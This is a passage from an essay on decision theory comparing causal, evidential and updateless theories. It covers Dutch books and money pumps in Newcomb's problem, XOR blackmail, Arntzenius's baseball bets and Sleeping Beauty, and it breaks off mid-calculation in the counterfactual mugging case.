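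In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that the agent should not stay with its first impression. If it decides not to press, it will come to expect that the predictor foresaw this and that it will win 50 cents. Pressing would then look worse, so the decision is stable. Deciding to press and perfect indecision also seem stable, but they are worth −$0.50 and $0 respectively. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent picks the best stable state, so it takes the bet and doesn't press the button. A more permissive version might still allow the loss.

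This reply depends on the size of Ahmed's bet. If the stakes were less than half as large, neither pressing nor refraining would be stable, and the agent would stay undecided, as it would with no bet. Demski's bets can be as small as he likes, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

### An agent that knows what it will do

A causalist can also deny that p is above zero. An agent that follows CDT in Newcomb's problem may be certain that it will take both boxes. The causal and conditional expectations agree for that act and differ only for taking one box, which the agent is sure it won't do. A contract on taking one box is then worth nothing to the agent at any time. Demski accepts that his argument does not apply to such an agent. The possible loss also shrinks in proportion to p, so the bookie can make very little from unlikely acts.

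His first answer is that real agents are rarely certain what they will choose, since they cannot know the result of their reasoning before they have done it. His second is that a decision theory should give good advice to everyone, including agents that sometimes act at random or do not always follow the theory.

A critic of the revised version tested the second answer on an agent that performs every act with some tiny probability and controls only which act gets the remaining probability. Before the decision, this agent buys a contract on an unlikely act. It then chooses to perform its favourite act and sell the contract. If chance makes it perform the unlikely act instead, it still holds the contract, which pays only in that case. The bookie therefore has no sure profit, for the same reason as in the cosmic-ray case. Demski replies that, under CDT, the agent should still sell if it were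 choosing the unlikely act. This is weaker evidence against CDT, because the agent performs that act only by chance and not by following CDT.

The argument is therefore strongest when an agent's deliberation could lead it to either act, as in Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer. Appel objected to the first version, but much of the objection also applies to the second.

### What agreement would require of CDT

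*Dutch-Booking CDT* concludes that causal expectations should equal conditional ones for any act with a positive probability. Causal beliefs would then have to reflect the connection between a choice and a prediction of it, even though neither causes the other. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that assigned a positive probability to taking one box would have to expect $990,000 from doing so, and would therefore take one box. It would still use CDT's formula, but it would no longer take both boxes, as most causalists think it should.

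Demski supports this constraint with an example that involves no bets. An agent repeatedly plays matching pennies against someone who always knows its move, so the other move would always have won. The agent's causal expectation is half a unit for either move, so it turns down a quarter of a unit for sitting out. It wins nothing in any round but keeps expecting half a unit. Demski thinks that agents should not have causal expectations that experience could correct so easily. A causalist can answer that the expectation was about what each move would have brought about, and that the unplayed move would have won.

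In the revised version, Demski says he now regards the argument as a case only for agreement between the expectations of CDT and EDT, not for EDT over CDT. A causal theory can have expectations about acts with zero probability, but EDT has none. He also thinks that in one puzzle, Troll Bridge, a causal theory whose expectations agree with the conditional ones does better than EDT. In a later note on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, another post in the series, he withdraws support for the direction that post proposed but keeps most of its specific observations.

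The weaker conclusion is correct. The bets show that an agent loses money by valuing the same contract in two ways. The agent could avoid the loss by using causal expectations both times, but it would then be betting against its own beliefs about what will happen. It therefore has a reason to change its causal expectations, though only for acts that it might really choose.

### Deriving evidential decision theory from bets

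In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski had attempted the more ambitious task of deriving EDT itself from losses to a bookie. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. It starts with one proposition, and the bookie offers trades for other propositions, money and contracts, then tests which propositions hold.

Demski says the agent regrets a result if it is no better than what the agent would have got by keeping its starting position. If the agent has traded for a different proposition, it regrets the result only if that result is no better than *anything* the starting position could have led to. A generalised Dutch book is a strategy that makes the agent regret every possible result and leaves it strictly worse off in at least one.

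One of his theorems is that if A and B exclude each other, "A or B" cannot rank above both or below both. Suppose an agent prefers "tea or coffee" to tea, and tea to coffee. A bookie gives the agent tea, then charges it a small fee to swap the tea for "tea or coffee". The bookie then checks which drink the agent got. The agent has either tea minus the fee or coffee minus the fee, and both are worse than the tea it started with.

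Demski uses similar arguments to show that the agent's preferences must be transitive, that its degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and that it must value a proposition at the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. This is a version of Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, except that it allows infinitely small values and probabilities. Demski also proves the converse, that an agent of this kind can avoid every generalised Dutch book.

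The theorems assume that no possible proposition has probability zero, which Demski's argument against CDT also needs. An agent certain that it will take both of Newcomb's boxes would give away a ticket that pays $1 if it takes only one. Giving the ticket away leaves it $1 worse off if it then takes one box and makes no difference otherwise. Demski's definition counts this as a generalised Dutch book because it treats a result that is merely no better as regret, but the agent faces only a risk of loss, not a sure loss. A causalist who is certain of taking both boxes has little reason to worry about that risk.

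The derivation does not settle the dispute with CDT either, because it treats an option as a proposition that the agent would like to be true. It does not separately represent what an act would cause, so a causalist would reject the setup itself.

Demski had to add assumptions about money as he went along to make the proofs work, and he wonders whether slightly different definitions would have produced a different theory. He is also uneasy that the agent must in effect forget its earlier choices and respond only to the current offer. The professorship candidate lost $60 by trading this way, but kept most of it when looking ahead.

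## A blackmail letter and a baseball bet on which evidential decision theory loses

An agent that follows EDT refuses the seller's two boxes and loses nothing to Demski's bookie, because it values an act the same way before and during a choice. New information can still change that value. An agent that foresees such a change, and dislikes the choice it will lead to, has a reason to pay to prevent that choice. In all the main cases against EDT, the agent receives information shortly before it chooses.

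### The termite letter

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, accurate and greedy predictor has found out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts how she would respond to a letter asking her for $1,000, and he sends the letter only if the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this.

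The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In the reference entry *termite dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
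| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose the letter arrives and she follows EDT. If she pays, she must be in the top right cell and has lost $1,000. If she refuses, she must be in the bottom left cell and has lost $1,000,000. She therefore pays.

The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose the chance of termites was 10% before the letter came, and the predictor predicts her response correctly 99% of the time. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and about 92% if she refuses. Her expected loss is then about $2,100 if she pays and $917,000 if she refuses. She would still pay if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

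A homeowner who follows CDT refuses, because her response won't change whether the house has termites. If her probability that it does is q, refusing costs her $1,000,000q on average, and paying costs her $1,000 more, whatever q is. Levinstein and Soares reject CDT for other reasons, but they agree that she should refuse and call the link between her payment and the state of the house spurious.

An agent that is almost certain it follows EDT expects to pay, so when the letter arrives, it can infer before paying that the house is almost certainly sound. This gives it a reason to hesitate, but EDT still requires it to pay, because refusing would be evidence that the house is not sound.

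### What paying costs on average

Let p be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. Someone who would pay gets the letter only when the house is sound, so she loses an average of

$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p).

Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000p on average. The payer loses (1 − p) × $1,000 more, and her house is no less likely to have termites. If p is 0.1, she loses an extra $900 on average. This is an expected loss rather than a sure one, because one time in ten she has termites, receives no letter and pays nothing.

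*Cheating Death in Damascus* compares the two responses as if the payer loses $1,000 whether or not she has termites, which would make paying $1,000 worse than refusing. But a perfect predictor never sends the letter to a payer with termites, so she pays only when she has none. Paying is still the worse response, but its expected cost is less than $1,000.

The two sides disagree about whether the $1,000 she pays after receiving the letter is a fee, just as they disagree about the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind in Newcomb's problem. A payment made before any letter arrives would avoid this dispute.

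### A fee to stay off the mailing list

The following offer, which is invented and not part of the published case, adds such a payment. Suppose p is 0.1. Before the predictor sends any letters, he offers to take the homeowner off his mailing list for $500. She knows how he decides whom to write to, and she knows that she would pay if she got the letter. Her decision about the fee gives her no evidence about whether she has termites.

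If she stays on the list, she has a 90% chance of receiving the letter and paying $1,000, so she expects to lose $900. Leaving the list costs $500, so under EDT she pays the fee.

| | Pays the $500 fee | Refuses the fee, pays if the letter comes | Refuses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites (10%) | −$1,000,500 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| No termites (90%) | −$500 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Average | −$100,500 | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |

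Paying the fee leaves her $500 worse off in both rows than refusing both requests. She knows the whole arrangement in advance and could refuse both times, so this sure loss meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump. The pump is also forcing, because EDT requires her to pay if the letter comes and therefore to pay the fee now. It works with any fee below $900.

She is like the causal decision theorist who paid $0.20 on Monday to avoid an offer of boxes on Tuesday. Both would have preferred to refuse everything, but they pay because they predict that they won't.

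### Whether the letter's arrival excuses her

Unlike the buyer, the homeowner may learn something between her two decisions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer excuse a change of mind that new information explains. They also list XOR blackmail as a case where EDT recommends one thing beforehand and another later.

The letter changes what her response indicates. Before it comes, learning that she would refuse its demand would leave the chance of termites at 10%, but once it has come, learning that she will refuse would make termites certain. An evidentialist can say that she is now answering a different question, so a different answer should not be surprising.

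*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) argues that this kind of change is a fault when someone can see it coming. It proposes a principle called Weak Desire Reflection, which says that how much a person wants something now should equal the average of how much they expect to want it later, if all they do in between is learn something. The argument compares a person's later self to a friend who has the same initial beliefs and values but more information. If the friend is allowed to give advice but not to share the information, the person should follow the advice. They should trust a better-informed later self for the same reason.

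EDT violates the principle because it uses conditional probabilities. Suppose the homeowner is almost certain she would pay, so she assigns a probability of about 0.9 to receiving the letter.

| | If the letter comes (90%) | If it does not come (10%) | Average | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of termites | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of termites, given that she would refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

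Her possible future beliefs about termites average out to her current belief, as they should, but the same is not true of her belief about termites conditional on refusing, which EDT uses to evaluate a refusal. She knows that the letter will probably make refusing look far worse to her than it does now. CDT uses only unconditional beliefs about what an act might bring about, and Arntzenius shows that it satisfies the principle if it distinguishes those possibilities finely enough.

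An evidentialist can reject the principle and say that a later self with more information may still choose badly by the present self's standards. That makes her payment to the predictor easier to understand, but she pays the mailing-list fee before any letter arrives, when EDT itself ranks refusing both requests $500 above paying the fee.

The same excuse might also cover the agent with Allais's preferences. In the pump against those preferences, the agent learned the result of a die roll between the trader's two offers and chose according to it. If news between two choices is enough to excuse a fee, it might excuse that agent too. An evidentialist who accepts the money-pump argument for independence therefore needs to explain why the letter is a better excuse than the die. The explanation could be that the letter changes what the agent's act is evidence for, whereas the die only rules out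 some of the possible outcomes. That difference is real, but Gustafsson's definition makes no exception for it. The homeowner still loses $500 whatever the state of her house, even though she has a better excuse than the buyer of the boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The letter gives the homeowner's response evidential importance it did not have before. New information can also remove such importance, as in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Oesterheld and Conitzer trace to Gibbard and Harper. The predictor still puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other, but the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing.

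Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so under both EDT and CDT it should take both. The predictor foresees this, so agents that follow either theory usually find only the $1,000, while agents that would leave the $1,000 usually find the million.

As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, this is only a forgone gain. Arntzenius considers it insane to leave $1,000 behind in plain view, and thinks the wealth of those who do so is no evidence of who is rational. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that who does better depends on how one measures success. Among agents looking at the same contents, those who take both boxes always do better. One-boxers do better only if the comparison includes the fact that they usually face a full box. Schwarz thinks this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but adds that the result depends on the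 environment.

Before looking inside the boxes, an agent that follows EDT would prefer to commit itself to taking one box, even if the predictor has already filled them. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use this preference to get the agent to pay to avoid information. In their Optional Newcomb case, one box starts out opaque, and the experimenters will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has foreseen both of the agent's decisions. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it sees the contents, so it expects the opaque box to be empty in that case. If it doesn't see them, it will take only the opaque box, which it expects to contain $1 million. It therefore pays the $1 to keep the contents hidden.

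The contents are already fixed, so paying $1 not to look and then taking the opaque box is certain to leave the agent $1 worse off than looking and then taking the same box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to remain ignorant. A causal decision theorist would pay up to the same amount before a brain scan to commit to taking one box.

Isaacs and Levinstein do not consider this their strongest case against EDT. The agent gets something for its dollar, because not knowing the contents stops it from making a later choice that it now thinks is bad. Seeing the contents also explains the agent's change of mind, just as the letter's arrival explains the homeowner's.

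### Betting on the Red Sox

Arntzenius describes a case in which EDT leads to repeated losses. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Mary must bet on one team before each game.

| Mary's bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Wins $1 | Loses $2 | Gains $0.70 |
| Red Sox | Loses $1 | Wins $2 | Loses $0.70 |

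Backing the Yankees is clearly better. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both Mary's choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose. Mary follows EDT, so if she hears that she will lose, she backs the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 on them and $2 on the Yankees. She also backs the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, because she would win $2 on them and only $1 on the Yankees.

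She therefore always backs the weaker team. Before nine games in ten, she hears that she will lose, and she loses an average of 70 cents per game. A bettor who follows CDT assumes that his bet cannot influence the result. He thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, so he backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per game. *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz's commentary on Ahmed's book, includes these bets and the transparent boxes among the cases where followers of EDT do worse on average than those of another rule.

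The causal bettor's success depends on Arntzenius's assumption that the bettor does not know he follows CDT and has no opinion about which bet he will make. If he knew that he always backs the Yankees and heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox would win, which would give him a reason to back them instead. Mary's choice doesn't need this assumption, because the Red Sox bet is better for her after either announcement.

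The case is not a money pump as it stands. Her loss is an expected loss, since she wins $2 on some games, and she can't avoid all risk because Arntzenius requires her to choose one of the two bets.

### Ahmed and Price's reply

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of bets. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed defends EDT by comparing the example to a medical check-up. People can pay $1 for a check-up on Monday mornings and receive a prescription if they need one. They usually go only when they already feel unwell, so they are ill in 90% of the weeks when they have a check-up and in only 10% of the weeks when they don't.

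| | Well this week | Ill this week | Average across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No check-up | 2 | −1 | 1.7 |

Across the population, people who skip the check-up do much better. But someone who has felt faint and dizzy all weekend should ignore that average, because they are almost certainly ill, and ill people who go do better than those who don't. Ahmed thinks Mary is in the same position once she has heard the announcement. The 70-cent figure covers all bets on each team, but she knows whether her next bet is among the losing bets or the winning ones. Bets on the Red Sox lose less when they lose and win more when they win.

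The reply shows that each of Mary's bets is the best one given what EDT counts as relevant. But the comparison with the check-up is weaker for her betting policy as a whole. The predictor's announcement depends on which team Mary would back, whereas a dizzy spell on Sunday doesn't depend on whether the person would see a doctor on Monday. Mary mostly hears bad news because of how she bets, and if she backed the Yankees whatever she heard, she would hear good news before 90% of the same games.

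Ahmed defends Mary much as causalists defend taking both boxes. They say that two-boxers made the best of the contents they faced, and he says that Mary makes the best of the announcement she hears. He still thinks that the average winnings of one-boxers count against CDT in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent there has not seen the contents and so cannot use the average for a narrower group. This distinction is consistent, but it makes "why aren't you rich?" a good question only for an agent that has learned nothing relevant.

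### If Mary may decline

Discussion of Ahmed's book has treated the baseball bets as a money pump against EDT. One can test this by letting Mary decline any bet and having the predictor announce whether she will win a bet. If she hears that she won't, she declines, because both bets would lose and declining costs nothing. If she hears that she will, she backs the Red Sox and wins $2.

Suppose Mary can also decline to bet. Before a game that the Yankees are going to win, the predictor can truthfully tell her only that she won't win a bet, because if she were told she would win, she would back the Red Sox and lose. She therefore declines. Before a game that the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would come true, since she would back the Red Sox if told she would win and decline if told she wouldn't. Mary never loses money, and she gains between nothing and 20 cents per game on average.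 Someone who always backed the Yankees would average 70 cents, so instead of an expected loss, Mary now has a forgone gain of at least 50 cents per game.

Someone could still charge Mary to avoid hearing the announcement. Without it, she would back the Yankees and expect to gain 70 cents, so she would pay 40 cents for earplugs. Whichever team won, she would then have 40 cents less than if she had listened and backed the Yankees anyway. But she would still expect a profit of 30 cents, which she could not have secured by refusing every offer. The mailing-list fee is the clearer money pump because it leaves her with a worse version of what she had at the start, while the earplugs only leave her with less than another plan would have.

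One could also defend Mary by saying that she and the causal bettor had different opportunities, since they heard different announcements. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells tries to rule out this kind of defense by arguing that followers of EDT can end up poorer than followers of CDT even when both have the same opportunities. Ahmed replied in 2020 that Wells had not described a problem in which this happens. Winning less than a follower of CDT would in itself be a forgone gain rather than a sure loss.

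### Paying to avoid bad news

In all these cases, an agent that pays in advance is protecting itself from a later choice. David Lewis raised a different objection in 1981, writing that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". He meant that it advises people to arrange for good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think that Newcomb's problem does not prove this, since other theories recommend taking one box for different reasons. They offer a case in which the payment affects only the news.

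John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. Before that, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, so he doesn't know which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

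John now sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he may see red in both rounds, in which case the second light adds no information and the chance of tails is 90%. Or he may see green and then red, in which case the lights cancel out and the chance is 50%. He doesn't know which is the case, so his confidence in tails falls between the two. If he weights every red light he might be looking at by its chance of occurring, his confidence is about 87%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares enough about the difference.

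John's payment cannot change the coin, and the only later decision that could depend on what he sees is whether to pay again. He is sure to lose $1 or $2 however the coin landed. The case doesn't involve any unusual predictor, since he only has to know how he would behave in a given situation. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore consider it stronger than XOR blackmail. They add that the memory loss is not essential, because twins who are sure to choose alike would raise the same problem.

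The argument depends on how John should reason about a light when he doesn't know which round he is in. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, he learns from seeing red only that at least one of the lights is red. Paying would then give him no better news about the coin, so EDT would not recommend it. But the thesis has a strange consequence if the captors replace each green light with the series green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. John would be certain to see both colours, so on this view he would learn nothing about the coin from the lights, even though red would still appear more often after tails.

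## Bets on a coin toss with memory loss

John saw a red light without knowing which round he was in, so he had to form a belief about his own position in time as well as about the coin. The standard puzzle about such beliefs is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but cannot tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

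Halfers answer 1/2. That was her probability on Sunday, and she always knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she does. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

### Two bets that always lose

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) reviews a Dutch book against halfers that Christopher Hitchcock described in 2004. On Sunday, the bookie sells a halfer a $15 ticket that pays $31 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her a $10 ticket that pays $21 on heads. Each payout is $1 higher than in Hitchcock's version, where she is indifferent to each bet, so she wants both.

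| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −$15 | $16 |
| Monday ticket | $11 | −$10 |
| Tuesday ticket | No offer | −$10 |
| Total | −$4 | −$4 |

A halfer who follows CDT values the Sunday ticket and each waking ticket at 50 cents above its price. She values the waking tickets this way because she thinks heads and tails are equally likely and she cannot influence what she does at any other waking. She therefore buys every ticket and is certain to lose $4. She can predict on Sunday that the waking tickets will cost her $4.50 on average, but she still buys the Sunday ticket because refusing it would not stop her from buying the others.

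Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that a follower of EDT would calculate differently, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust applied this to Hitchcock's bets in 2008. Buying a ticket now is evidence that Beauty also buys one at the other waking, if there is one, so she counts the loss on tails as $20. Even if she gives heads a probability of 1/2, the ticket is worth 1/2 × $11 − 1/2 × $20 = −$4.50 to her, so she refuses.

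Rachael Briggs generalised the point in 2010. If Beauty always has the same information when she wakes, no Dutch book works against a halfer who follows EDT or a thirder who follows CDT. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

W is a possible course of events, P(W) is its probability on Sunday, N(W) is the number of wakings in it, and X(W) is what one bet gains or loses. The thirder uses N(W) in her beliefs, giving more weight to courses of events with more wakings. The halfer who follows EDT uses it to calculate the payoff, because she expects to make the same bet at every waking.

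A thirder who follows EDT includes N(W) twice, and Briggs found a Dutch book against her as well. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates this Dutch book with stakes that can vary slightly. In one version, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and the waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Anyone who takes every bet loses $2 either way. The table shows how much each kind of agent expects to gain from a waking bet.

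| Beauty's answer and theory | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, CDT | $0.50 | −$6.50 |
| 1/3, CDT | −$3.00 | −$2.33 |
| 1/2, EDT | −$4.50 | −$3.50 |
| 1/3, EDT | −$9.67 | $1.67 |

Halfers could therefore treat Hitchcock's Dutch book as a problem for CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer this way, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. Conitzer's own variant makes this defence harder because, in it, followers of EDT accept bets that guarantee them a loss, whichever answer they give.

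### White, black and grey rooms

In this variant, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. She can see the colour of her room but has no other clue to what day it is.

Two fair coins determine the colours of the rooms. The first has a white side and a black side and sets the colour of Monday's room. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

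The bookie makes two kinds of offer:

- **Sunday ticket:** costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands grey.
- **Room ticket:** costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands on "opposite". He offers it whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one.

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | White | White | Black | Black |
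| Tuesday's room | Grey | Black | White | Grey |
| Sunday ticket | $22 | −$20 | −$20 | $22 |
| Monday's room ticket | −$24 | $9 | $9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's room ticket | No offer | $9 | $9 | No offer |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Each column has a probability of 1/4. The Sunday ticket pays $21 on average, so Beauty buys it under either theory.

If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last column. Each of the other three columns contains exactly one waking in a white room and one in a room of another colour, so halfers and thirders both give each column a probability of 1/3. The second coin therefore landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3.

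Under CDT, the room ticket is worth 2/3 × $33 = $22. It costs $24, so she refuses it.

Under EDT, she also considers what her choice indicates about the black room. The two colours play exactly the same role in the setup, so if she buys in a white room, she would almost certainly buy in a black one. If the second coin landed on "opposite", she therefore expects to buy two tickets and gain $18. If it landed grey, she buys one and loses $24. Her expected gain is

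2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4.

She buys the ticket, and by the same reasoning she buys it in a black room. She loses $2 however the coins land.

One could try to defend the halfer by changing how she counts wakings. If she left grey rooms out of the count, her credence in "opposite" would stay at 1/2 when she saw white, and she would value the room ticket at −$3 and refuse it. Conitzer thinks this exclusion would be hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and Beauty's beliefs about a coin should not depend on which bets someone plans to offer her.

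The bookie does not need to know more than Beauty. Hitchcock described a set of bets that beats a thirder, but only if the bookie offers one of them on Monday and never on Tuesday, which requires information that Beauty lacks. Here the bookie could sleep and lose his memory whenever she does, because he only has to see the colour of the room.

### Evidence about a different room

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty wakes in a white room, EDT has her count what she would gain by buying in a black room if the coin landed on "opposite", but not what she would lose there. She would lose money in a black room only if the coins landed black and grey, and she can rule that out because she is in a white room.

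The argument works only if an act can be evidence about what one does when one has different but symmetric information. Briggs's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

The evidence need not be very strong. Let r be the amount by which buying now, instead of refusing, raises the probability that she buys in the other room. The ticket is then worth 2/3 × ($9 + $9r) − 1/3 × $24, or $6r − $2, so she buys it whenever r is greater than 1/3.

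If a defender of EDT rejects the premise, r is zero and Beauty values the ticket at −$2, as a follower of CDT does. She refuses it, so the Dutch book fails. The defender might add to the story a brain scan showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to make decisions in white rooms and black rooms. Conitzer agrees that this could remove the connection, but a critic can equally suppose the scan showed that colour has no effect on her decisions. The Dutch book has to work in only one version of the story to show a problem.

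The premise that the two choices are connected is hard to reject even without a scan. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. EDT evaluates an act by everything the act is evidence for, so someone who accepts that the two choices are connected but ignores the connection is no longer following EDT. Conitzer suggests falling back on a restricted theory that would still count an act as evidence about things like a predictor's forecast, but doubts that anyone can coherently separate the evidence that counts from the evidence that doesn't.

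### Choosing a plan on Sunday

If Beauty could choose on Sunday how to respond to each room colour, she would buy only the Sunday ticket. With that ticket included, refusing every room ticket gains an average of $1, buying only in white rooms loses an average of 50 cents, and buying in both white and black rooms loses $2. Halfers and thirders make this comparison in the same way because it uses the coins' Sunday probabilities.

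Later work examines when a person who decides at each waking could still follow the best advance plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) reports a result from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). A plan is stable if Beauty, expecting to follow it in all other respects, never wants to depart from it when she wakes. The best advance plan is always stable for a certain kind of halfer who follows EDT. Every plan that is stable for this kind of halfer is also stable for a thirder who follows CDT.

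This is consistent with Conitzer's Dutch book. In the theorem, an act is evidence only about what the agent does in situations with exactly the same information, so the theorem leaves out the connection between white and black rooms.

A stable plan need not be the best one. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, without remembering earlier wakings. Her payment depends on how many times she presses Right.

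| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

If she can randomise, her best plan is to press Right about 15% of the time, which earns about $221 on average. Always pressing Right earns only $100, but it is stable under CDT because, if she presses Right at the other two wakings, pressing Left now would reduce her payment from $100 to nothing. Always pressing Right is not stable under EDT, because pressing Left now would be evidence that she presses Left every time. But a plan can also be stable under EDT without being the best, when reaching a better plan means changing the response to two different situations at once. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which such a plan is worth 1 and the best plan is worth 1.25.

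Ordinary bets avoid this difficulty because each bet's payoff does not depend on the others. Conitzer proves that in such cases a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest average payoff available in advance, as long as her actions do not affect her later wakings or what she knows during them. She therefore cannot accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, since refusing them all would be better.

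Good results from answering 1/3 are poor evidence that 1/3 is correct, because a false belief can lead to better results than a true one. Suppose a biased coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and the game with three wakings takes place only if it does. On tails, Beauty instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. She follows CDT, doesn't randomise and expects to press the same button every time. If she believes the true odds, she presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly thinks tails has the 99% chance, she presses Left and averages $201.

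Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the approach to Newcomb's problem. The predictor may forecast the choice by simulating the agent, who cannot tell whether they are the simulation. If the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation, taking one box is better under CDT by 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, while doing so in reality forgoes $1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of problems, suitable beliefs about being a simulation make the policy that is best to choose in advance acceptable under CDT. The result can fail when a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the prediction jump.

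### Whether forgetting excuses the loss

Beauty does not need the lost memories to avoid losing money. She can plan to refuse every room ticket using only what she knew on Sunday and still knows when she wakes. A follower of CDT loses the same memories and still refuses the tickets. Beauty's losses can therefore still be relevant to rational choice, even though memory loss is not a mistake in reasoning.

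Conitzer also shows that the loss can occur without forgetting. Two psychological twins, White and Black, share a bank account and want only to increase its balance. The experimenters wake White alone with probability 1/4, Black alone with probability 1/4, and both, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. The bookies offer each twin half of the Sunday ticket, then a room ticket if she wakes. A twin who wakes thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other is awake too, and EDT gives the same expected gain of $4 as before. Each twin buys what she is offered, and the account loses $2 for certain.

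Conitzer admits that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than one person's loss. Two rational people in a prisoner's dilemma can both end up worse off than they needed to be. But they want different things, whereas the twins lose even though they want the same thing.

Situations like Beauty's may also be less unusual for software. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that may not store information about the driver, and copies of a program that run without access to one another's data. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI systems and teams should judge their choices by the payoff expected in advance, but accepts that a person may care more about their current self.

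*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the advance standard. It argues that on waking, Beauty is no longer in her Sunday position and should act on the beliefs she has now. If she could have bound herself on Sunday to refuse the later bets, she would have, so the post denies that her theory makes her predictably exploitable.

That reply depends on the commitment being free. Suppose that in Conitzer's variant the bookie drops the Sunday ticket and offers to cancel the room tickets for $2. Beauty follows EDT and expects to lose $3 on them, so she pays on Sunday, with her memory intact. She could have kept the $2 by refusing every offer.

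## Updateless decision theory and the coin toss already lost

Beauty could have kept her $2 by choosing a plan on Sunday and following it when she woke. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) always acts on the policy that looked best in advance, even if it has since learned something that makes doing so look like a waste of money.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case that challenges this idea. A predictor called Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000 only if he predicts that it would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of this when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. The agent will never deal with him again, so paying cannot lead to a better offer later.

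Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

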